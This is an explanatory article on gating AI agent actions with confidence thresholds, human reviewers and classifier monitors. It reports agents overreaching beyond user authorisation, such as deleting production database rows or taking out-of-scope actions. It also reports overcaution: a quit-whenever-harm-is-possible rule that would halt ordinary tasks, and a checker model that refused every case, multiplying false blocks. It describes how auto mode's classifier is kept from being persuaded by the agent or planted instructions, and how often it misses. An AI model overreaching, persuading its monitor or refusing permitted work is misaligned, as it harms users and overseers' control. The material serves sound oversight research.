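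The researchers run the whole system on calibration tasks with each pair of thresholds. They check that average success is above a chosen floor and that no more than 70% of steps go to the cloud. A pair passes if a system that failed either requirement would be very unlikely to produce results that good. With 20 pairs and a 10% overall limit on the chance of a false pass, the limit for each pair is 0.5%. Among the pairs that pass, the researchers choose the one that uses the fewest reasoning tokens.

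This method met both requirements on MBPP, HotpotQA and a simulated household robot, and used 43–65% fewer reasoning tokens than calibrated deferral with full reasoning. On MBPP, the deferral-only version exceeded the cloud limit on average. The success floors were modest, though, at 69%, 22% and 52%.

### Splitting an error budget

The evidence can also come from other agents. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages their probabilities and records the leading answer's probability and its lead over the next. It then looks up past debates with similar values and calculates the share in which the leading answer was right. The system acts if a cautious lower bound on that share reaches the threshold, continues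 if rounds remain, and otherwise defers to a human.

The operator chooses a budget $\beta$, the largest tolerated share of all questions on which the system acts wrongly. The method splits it into three parts:

$$\beta=\delta+\alpha+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ covers the chance that the lower bound is too high because of an unlucky calibration sample, $\alpha$ covers errors that remain when the bound is valid, and $\varepsilon$ covers information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. The threshold is $1-\alpha$. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.03 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.02, so a budget of 0.15 leaves 0.10 for $\alpha$ and gives a threshold of 0.90.

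To get the lower bound, the method subtracts one correction for differences between the new debate and its neighbours, and another for chance:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(T m/\delta)}{2k}},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $m$ the number of neighbourhood sizes it tries and $k$ the number of neighbours. With four rounds, three sizes and the largest neighbourhood of 512, this second correction is 0.076. Even if all 512 neighbours were right, the bound could not exceed 0.924. With these settings, the system can therefore never act on a budget below about 12.6%, however accurate the models are.

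Because of this caution, the system used only 9–12% of its error budget on the benchmarks where it acted. It answered up to 84% of questions itself, with up to 96% accuracy. On harder sets it deferred. A simple confidence threshold tuned separately for each task could match the quality of its accepted answers, but the operator can set the error budget before seeing test results, without searching for a good threshold on each task.

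### Telling an agent to quit

The simplest way to stop a long task is to tell the agent that it may quit. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in 144 scenarios with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions in each scenario left out something important. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt, one that allowed the agent to quit, and one that required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. A judge model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

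Permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average across 12 model configurations. The explicit requirement raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The averages hide large differences:

| Model | Quit rate | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
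| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because most models were already doing these tasks badly. Every scenario was also designed to contain a risk, so the study did not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon a safe task. Taken literally, a rule to quit whenever harm is possible would stop nearly every task. The prompt is an easy protection to add to an agent with no other gate, but an operator should measure how often it makes the agent quit ordinary work unnecessarily.

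### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *ReDAct* | None, only a target for average escalations | New tasks produce scores like those in calibration |
| Shaikh | A limit on the extra cost caused by inaccurate confidence, for a simple rule that compares finishing with escalating | Known costs and a larger model that is equally accurate on all cases |
| Farzaneh and Simeone | With 90% probability, average task success above the floor and cloud use below the limit | New tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks |
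| Wang and colleagues | Wrong actions on at most a share $\beta$ of questions | Valid allowances for differences between neighbours and for lost information |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | None | The model follows the instruction |

Only the guarantee from Farzaneh and Simeone covers the outcome of a whole multi-step task. Because they measure complete runs, they don't need to know how the step errors depend on each other. The guarantee is an average over all types of task. If no pair of thresholds passes, their agent falls back to acting alone at every step. This keeps cloud use within its limit but gives up the guarantee on success, so an operator worried about harmful actions should make the agent stop instead.

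Wang and colleagues count errors over all questions, including deferred ones, in their error budget. If the system acts on a share $a$ of the questions, the limit on the error rate among its actions is $\alpha+\varepsilon+\delta/a$. With a budget of 0.15, the limit is 18% when the system acts on half the questions.

### Choosing where to gate

Gating every step creates more chances to catch errors, but also more false rejections. In the running example, the gate at 0.80 holds back 10% of correct decisions. If those holds are independent, it would interrupt 88% of 20-step tasks in which the agent makes no mistakes. That may be acceptable when an interruption means a quick call to a larger model, but not when it means waiting for a person. Step gates therefore suit tasks where escalation is quick and errors soon spoil later steps.

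If a person has to respond, gating only the irreversible steps makes more sense. With two such steps in a task, the same gate would needlessly interrupt 19% of error-free tasks. The score at those steps has to cover all the earlier steps as well, because an agent can correctly pay an invoice it wrongly selected ten steps earlier. Reversible errors still need some limit, since they can use up the time or steps the task requires. A cap on repeated actions or total steps can end such a task without a confidence score.

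A gate on the plan works best when errors have a common cause, such as a misread instruction. In the extreme case where the same 2% of tasks go wrong at every step, one good review of the plan could catch every failure. It would catch none if the errors came from separate tool faults. An operator can see which pattern is more common by marking the first error in a sample of failed tasks. For many agents, it is sensible to have a person approve the plan when the instruction is unclear, let a larger model take over uncertain steps, and require a strict check before anything irreversible. The operator should set the thresholds together, using complete runs, because each gate changes which cases reach the next.

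## Who checks the actions a gate holds back

The basic cost rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer can be wrong, the best threshold also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches.

### A threshold for a reviewer who misses errors

Suppose the reviewer catches a share $r$ of the agent's errors. Acting without review still has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_w$. A review costs $c_l$, and the errors it misses add $(1-r)(1-p)c_w$. Acting is at least as cheap as a review when

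$$(1-p)c_w\le c_l+(1-r)(1-p)c_w,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge 1-\frac{c_l}{r\,c_w}.$$

If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the confidence threshold is 0.95 for a perfect reviewer, 0.90 for one who catches half the errors, and about 0.63 for one who catches 13.6%. If the reviewer catches less than 5% of errors, a review costs more than it saves even when the action is certain to be wrong.

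The table shows the total cost of the 1,000 requests from the running example, with a review costing 1 and an error costing 20.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Threshold from the rule | No review | Gate at 0.80 | Gate at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 1,940 | 890 | 640 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1,940 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| 13.6% | 0.63 | 1,940 | 1,927 | 2,109 |

With the weakest reviewer in the table, lowering the gate's threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 saves 182. Improving that reviewer's catch rate to 50% saves another 437, so it can be worth improving the reviews before adjusting the threshold.

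Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a similar rule for people who check AI drafts. A check is worthwhile when the risk of an error, multiplied by the review's effectiveness and the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the reviewing time.

The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a right decision. If they wrongly block a share $s$ of right decisions, and each such block costs $c_s$, the threshold becomes

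$$\frac{r\,c_w-c_l}{r\,c_w+s\,c_s}.$$

With a reviewer who catches half the errors, the confidence threshold is 0.90. It falls to 0.86 if the reviewer also blocks 10% of right decisions and each wrongly blocked decision counts as much as 5 reviews.

### A classifier in place of the reviewer

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs commands or edits files. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, handles most of these approvals by judging whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier approves or blocks actions based on this judgement of risk rather than a numerical confidence, so its written instructions determine how cautious it is.

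In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described three tiers of actions:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, unless a rule is broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
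3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information and reasons before deciding. Both stages see only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. Without this information, however, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

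Anthropic measured false rejections on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use. It measured false acceptances on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Check | Safe actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

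The second stage can only release actions that the first flagged, so it can reduce false rejections but never false acceptances. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are mistakes even at these rates. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, the two stages together block 83 of the dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only about 17% of blocks are correct. With the first stage alone, about 1% would be correct. The second stage releases about 8,100 safe actions and 10 dangerous ones. Releasing them is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 false blocks.

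A person who reviewed every block would find that about five in six were false alarms. Auto mode instead sends each block back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user, or the program stops if there is no user to ask. At a false rejection rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 safe actions to accumulate twenty false blocks, so an early return to the user usually suggests a real problem. But false blocks can cluster when an agent keeps trying variations of the same action.

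### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment, published in August, with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester worked on coding tasks in a test environment, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran the classifier on the same commands.

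| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so adding a human check to those commands would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. An operator who wants people to back up a classifier therefore needs to know how many of the classifier's misses they catch, which can be far fewer than their overall catch rate suggests.

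Testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If avoiding one error is worth 20 reviews, that decline lowers the confidence threshold from 0.71 to about zero, so further reviews are barely worth doing.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

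Both comparisons have important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. In the experiment, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and none of their own code or data was at risk. Anthropic also didn't report how often either side blocked safe commands, so the experiment measures only one of the two errors. In the production comparison, users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do different work from those who use auto mode.

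The earlier article calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August and extended this to every plan in a later release. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Outside researchers have since reported harmful actions that auto mode failed to stop, for example in *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

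### Permission the user never stated

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes) does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code and two other coding agents. They gave the agents 128 operations tasks, such as deleting old experiment files, and marked each proposed action as authorised or out of scope. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The other two checkers approved 80% and 93% of their agents' out-of-scope actions.

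These rates don't necessarily show poor judgement. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the tool outputs. A user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it may delete only that user's own. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state which objects the agent could change, and asked the checkers to judge the same actions again:

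| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both errors fell because the checkers had better information. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results, because the researchers took the sentence from the benchmark's own answers. The verdicts were also unstable. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

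A stronger model did not bring the same benefit. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Code's checker, misses on those 24 actions fell from 10 to 1. But the new model refused to answer in all 197 cases that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Why people approve almost everything

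Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts with less and less attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The drop in the testers' catch rate after 50 prompts is more direct evidence of fatigue.

Many users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a good decision. For example, it showed a short command but not what the script behind it would do.

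Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so awareness of the risks may not be enough to prevent it. The sample was not representative, and the answers describe what developers believe they do.

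One remedy is to ask the user less often by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage and most actions need no approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. The protection depends on the user setting the right boundaries, and some tasks need access to things outside them.

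Another remedy is to ask people about something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this gap probably arises because plans are wrong more often than single commands are dangerous, but the 39% rate shows that users often push back when a prompt concerns the whole task. For individual commands, *Shall We Approve?* gives the approver a short report of a command's actual effects, such as deleted database tables. In tests with a model as the approver, a typical decision took about 3 seconds with or without the report, and the cost per task rose from \$0.017 to \$0.019.

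### Radiologists who still read every scan

Breast screening in Germany offers a different way to combine a confident model with human reviewers. Two radiologists normally read each woman's scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

In the PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. An AI system gave each examination a score for how suspicious it looked, and two thresholds divided the cases:

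| Score | Share of the AI group | What the radiologist saw |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsuspicious | 59.4% | A "normal" tag in the list of cases |
| Uncertain | About 39% | No AI verdict |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | An alert, but only after calling the case normal |

Radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged "normal". The alert, called the safety net, appeared only after the radiologist had made an independent judgement, which reduced the risk that the radiologist would copy the AI's answer. The radiologist then accepted or rejected the alert.

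The AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group. Recalls were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. One alert in 11 therefore led to a diagnosis that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. Only about one in 160 examinations overall led to a diagnosis, so an alert is far more worth checking than a random examination.

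The "normal" tag also changed how long radiologists spent on each case. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for cases tagged normal, 30 seconds for uncertain ones and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group. At the average of 39 seconds, reading all these examinations once takes about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found.

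Eisemann and colleagues also used existing data to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations, though they did not test this in a trial. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read.

Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so women were not assigned to groups at random. Some radiologists preferred it for cases already tagged as normal, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Some of the authors worked for the company that makes the system. Detecting more cancers may not improve health, because much of the increase came from an early form that does not always become dangerous. Only longer follow-up can show how many cancers both the radiologists and the AI missed.

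The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI system. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted and the threshold had to be recalibrated. A similar shift in a gate's scores changes both how many cases reach people and how many errors get through.

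### When held cases outrun the reviewers

Screening programmes can plan their staffing because they know roughly how many women will attend, but an agent's reviewers have a workload that changes with the threshold. In the running example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 increases held requests from 150 to 400 a day. If reviewers can check 300 a day, the backlog grows by 100 daily.

Waiting times rise well before that point. Suppose one reviewer can check 420 requests in an eight-hour day, and arrivals and review times vary at random. A standard queueing formula gives an average time from arrival to decision of about 2 minutes when 150 held requests arrive each day, and about 24 minutes when 400 arrive.

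The operator can account for this delay in the basic rule by adding it to the cost of a review. Suppose an error costs 20, a review costs 1, and the reviewer is perfect. If holding one more case delays the others at a cost of 1, the full cost of a review rises to 2 and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If the delay costs 4, the full cost is 5 and the threshold falls to 0.75.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) prove that under their model the system should act alone on more cases as the queue for human review grows. If the AI becomes less reliable, the system should send more cases to people, provided the extra damage from errors outweighs the extra congestion. In their simulation of a content-moderation team, a threshold that responded to both the queue and the AI's reliability had an average cost of 26, compared with 27 for one that responded only to the queue and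 58 for a fixed one. The fixed threshold may be an unfairly weak comparison. Its average queue was only 0.22 cases, so it sent very little to the reviewers even though they had time to spare.

Their model assumes that reviewers stay accurate under any workload. If accuracy falls, a stricter gate can let more errors through overall. Suppose a reviewer in the running example catches 90% of errors when checking 150 requests a day but only 50% when checking 400:

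| Threshold | Errors the gate lets through | Errors the reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37 | 6 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 42.5 | 54.5 |

The stricter gate has a much lower false acceptance rate, yet the whole system makes more errors and needs 250 more reviews.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 coding-agent actions. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reached 20%. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57% when the gate escalated every action and 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. These figures depend on the assumed decline, so they illustrate what fatigue could do but don't measure how quickly real reviewers tire.

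Even reviewers who aren't tired may check less carefully, because time spent on one case delays the others. Bartolucci and Vivo modelled a team that decides which AI drafts to examine. When risky drafts became more common, the queue grew, and a draft's risk of error had to reach 33%, up from 11%, before checking it was worthwhile. The team therefore skipped more drafts of intermediate risk.

A gate can account for the reviewer's condition. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) track how many cases a person has already handled and learn a policy that counts each new referral against that person's limited attention. Mou and colleagues instead use the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, so they don't have to assume a particular pattern of fatigue. Both methods beat ones that ignored changes in the reviewer,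 but the researchers tested them on simulated experts. Mou and colleagues' method also needs someone to verify the reviewer's past decisions, and those results may arrive late or not at all.

If the reviewers' time is fixed, an operator can cap the share of cases held. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) does this by raising the tolerated error rate until the expected number of reviews fits the available time. A cap limits the queue but lets more errors through, so it should apply first to low-stakes cases. If the threshold for payments dropped as much as the one for chat replies whenever reviewers were busy, the gate would be least strict about payments when reviewers had the least time to catch mistakes.

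Sometimes no threshold can both meet the safety limit and keep the review queue from growing without end. Wang and Rachev prove that this happens when cases too risky for the AI to handle alone arrive faster than people can review them. In the running example, reviewing every request that scores below 0.95 would mean 400 reviews a day, but the team has time for only 300. The operator could hire more reviewers, accept fewer requests or improve the score. With the extra check from the first example, a gate at 0.95 holds only 150 requests a day, half of what the team can review.

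## Testing a gate before and during use

An operator can test a gate in five steps:

1. Divide the labelled cases into three parts. Use the first to fit and calibrate the score, the second to choose the thresholds and the third for one final test. Keep cases from the same task or customer in the same part.
2. Before opening the third part, write down the thresholds, the costs of errors and reviews, and the contexts to report separately.
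3. Run the gate on live requests and record its decisions, but let the existing process decide what happens.
4. Give the gate control of a small share of low-stakes requests, then widen its scope in stages.
5. Audit random samples of accepted and held cases for as long as the gate is in use, and weight the results as described earlier.

Testing a gate on the same cases used to set its threshold gives misleading results. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) set a threshold so that an image classifier would answer 75% of its training pictures, but it answered only 64% of new ones. A sample of new, unlabeled cases is enough to correct this share, called coverage, but measuring errors requires labels.

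### Deciding without acting

The third step is often called shadow mode or, in medicine, a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists choosing risk thresholds as one use of these trials. Practice varies widely, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 but no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

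Live requests can reveal faults that a test set misses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that treated repeated text as a sign of invented content. On its first day in shadow mode, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated for good reason. The false alarm would have recurred daily, so the developers fixed the rule. The checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. If days are independent, the chance of an alarm on a given day is below about 11%, with 95% confidence. This result gives little evidence about false acceptances, because a checker that accepted everything would also have raised no alarms.

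*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the components of embodied agents. Sandbox tests found 60% of the detected faults, and shadow mode found the other 40%. Unstable retries appeared only in shadow mode, under live timing.

Shadow mode can't show what happens after the gate intervenes. A blocked agent may try another route, and reviewers may become less careful as their queue grows. To learn about these effects, the operator has to give the gate some control. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) suggests letting the gate start with narrow, low-risk approvals and clear-cut refusals, while people still review consequential actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full release only after the operator has tested monitoring and the means of switching back.

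Each stage should last long enough to produce useful evidence. In the running example, a gate at 0.95 accepts 600 requests a day. If it controls 5% of the traffic, it accepts 30 a day and needs ten days to accept 300.

### What to report

The table uses the same 1,000 requests as before. Half are high-stakes, where an error counts as much as 20 reviews, and half are low-stakes, where an error counts as much as 4.

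| Gate | Acts on | Errors | Selective accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for all | 850 | 37 | 95.6% | 38% | 10% | 594 |
| 0.90 for all, with a random half of the middle group | 725 | 24.5 | 96.6% | 25% | 22% | 569 |
| 0.95 for high stakes, 0.75 for low | 725 | 24.5 | 96.6% | 25% | 22% | 469 |
| 0.95 for all | 600 | 12 | 98.0% | 12% | 35% | 544 |
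| A random 50 requests from the top group | 50 | 1 | 98.0% | 1% | 95% | 962 |

The last two gates have the same selective accuracy, although one lets the agent act twelve times as often as the other. Comparing false acceptance rates would even favour the stricter gate. Its false rejection rate and total cost show that it blocks too many correct actions.

The overall rates also don't show how the dynamic threshold's errors differ by context. For high-stakes requests, its false acceptance rate is 12% and its false rejection rate is 35%. For low-stakes requests, those rates are 38% and 10%. The operator should therefore report both rates and the number of cases for each context, along with the total loss and the loss assigned to each type of error.

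A test should compare a dynamic threshold with two fixed ones, the one with the lowest total cost, here 0.95, and one that acts on the same share of cases. The second comparison is necessary because a gate can raise its accuracy just by acting less often. For example, a gate that picks 0.80 or 0.95 with equal probability for each request has a selective accuracy of 96.6%, one point higher than a fixed 0.80, but a fixed threshold with equal coverage does as well. The stakes-based gate also makes no fewer errors than a fixed threshold at that coverage, but its total cost is 100 lower because more of its errors are low-stakes. If a threshold instead changes because the score is more reliable in some contexts, it should make fewer errors than a fixed threshold at equal coverage.

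Unequal coverage can even reverse a comparison. Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for 75% coverage with both SelectiveNet, a network trained to decline some cases, and an ordinary classifier. On new pictures, SelectiveNet answered 80% and the ordinary classifier answered 64%. At roughly those coverages, SelectiveNet's error rate would have been about 0.9% and the ordinary classifier's no more than about 0.4%. When both answered 75%, SelectiveNet had the lower error rate, 0.48% against 0.63%.

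### Coverage curves and their areas

In the running example, the area under the curve of error rate against coverage (AURC) is 0.031. Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the expected error rate among accepted cases if the operator picks the coverage at random.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors at high confidence. An error raises the measured risk at every coverage that includes it, and raises it most when few other cases have been accepted. With 1,000 cases, an error in the most confident case adds about 0.0075 to the area, while an error in the 500th adds about 0.0007.

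Their alternative, AUGRC, replaces the error rate among accepted cases with the share of *all* cases that are both wrong and accepted. The most confident error then counts only twice as much as the 500th. With accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

The running example has an AUGRC of 0.020, compared with 0.049 for a random score and 0.005 for a perfect one. Averaged over all coverages, about 2% of requests are therefore errors the gate lets through. Traub and colleagues found that switching to AUGRC changed the ranking of scores on five of six datasets.

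These areas help a builder choose a score, but neither includes the stakes, so the choice of threshold still depends on total cost.

### How many cases a claim needs

If $n$ independent accepted cases contain no errors, the earlier calculation puts the error rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 300 such cases support the claim that fewer than 1% of accepted decisions are wrong. The same claim requires 473 cases if the sample contains one error, 628 if it contains two, and 773 if it contains three. The operator should fix the sample size in advance, because testing until the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic.

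For rates above zero, many evaluations use the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this fails on small samples. With no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for $k$ errors in $n$ cases is

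$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(k+\frac{z^2}{2}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}\right),\qquad z=1.96.$$

For the 17% of 52 overreaching actions that Claude Code's classifier missed, this formula gives the range of 9% to 30% mentioned earlier.

False acceptance is usually harder to measure than false rejection, because wrong decisions are rarer. Suppose the operator labels all 1,000 requests from one day. At a threshold of 0.95, the gate accepts 12 of 97 wrong decisions and holds back 315 of 903 right ones. The 95% confidence intervals are 7–20% for false acceptance and 32–38% for false rejection. To narrow the first interval, the operator needs more wrong decisions, and may have to collect known failures or construct some. Constructed failures can be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so it makes sense to report results for the two separately.

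These formulas also assume independent cases. Three hundred steps from 15 tasks provide much less evidence than 300 separate tasks, since one misunderstanding can affect every step of a task.

### Choosing the best result after the test

Suppose an operator tests 20 versions of a gate, each with a true error rate of 5%, on 200 accepted cases per version. Each version makes ten errors on average. If the results are independent, the version with the fewest errors makes only 4.7 on average, an apparent error rate of 2.4%, about half the true rate. Thresholds tested on the same cases give correlated results, so this underestimate is smaller, but it grows as the operator also varies prompts, scores and schedules.

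The same problem affects a threshold that just meets an error target on the data used to choose it. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services that return a probability for each option, using 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages. For each language, they found a threshold that kept the error rate at or below 5% on half the requests, then applied it to the other half. The error rate on the second half averaged 5.1–5.2%, but it exceeded 5% in about half of the trials.

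In a fixed-sequence test, the operator starts at the strictest threshold and calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. If that probability is below 10%, the threshold passes and the operator tries the next lower one. The operator stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. This guarantees that the overall chance of certifying a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit stays below 10%, because a mistake requires the first bad threshold in the sequence to pass. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports that simpler ways of choosing a threshold exceeded the error target in about half of the settings tested, compared with 7.8% for this test.

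The guarantee reduces coverage and requires more labels. A 5% limit needs at least 45 accepted cases without an error at the first threshold. With 300 labels per language, Yao and colleagues could certify a threshold in 63%, 55% and 11% of trials for the three services. With 500 labels, certification for Microsoft's service cut coverage from 81% to 74% in English and from 63% to 45% on average in the other languages, with failed trials counted as zero coverage.

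### Gaps between groups

A gate can raise an agent's overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Suppose an agent is right on 60 of 100 requests from one group, but only 20 of its right decisions and 20 of its wrong ones clear the threshold. Its accuracy for that group falls from 60% on all requests to 50% on those it acts on, because half of its wrong decisions clear the threshold but only a third of its right ones do.

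Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the classifier abstained more. On a language task, halving coverage raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Classifiers trained to be about equally accurate for all groups improved for every group when they abstained.

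Groups can also differ in how often the gate holds back correct answers. With a threshold of 0.9, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's service handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Lower accuracy explains part of this gap, but the gate also held back 49% of correct answers in Swahili, compared with 28% in English. Expected calibration error did not reveal this difference, because it was within 1.8 points of the English figure in every language.

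Setting a separate threshold for each group, or recalibrating the score for each group, helps when the same score means 95% accuracy in one group and 88% in another. Neither method improves a score that ranks the cases within a group badly.

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal coverage. When each language had its own threshold, set for a 5% error rate, coverage in English was still 17–19 percentage points above the average for the other languages. Translating requests into English before scoring reduced the gap to 7–14 points, although for OpenAI's service the improvement was within the margin of error.

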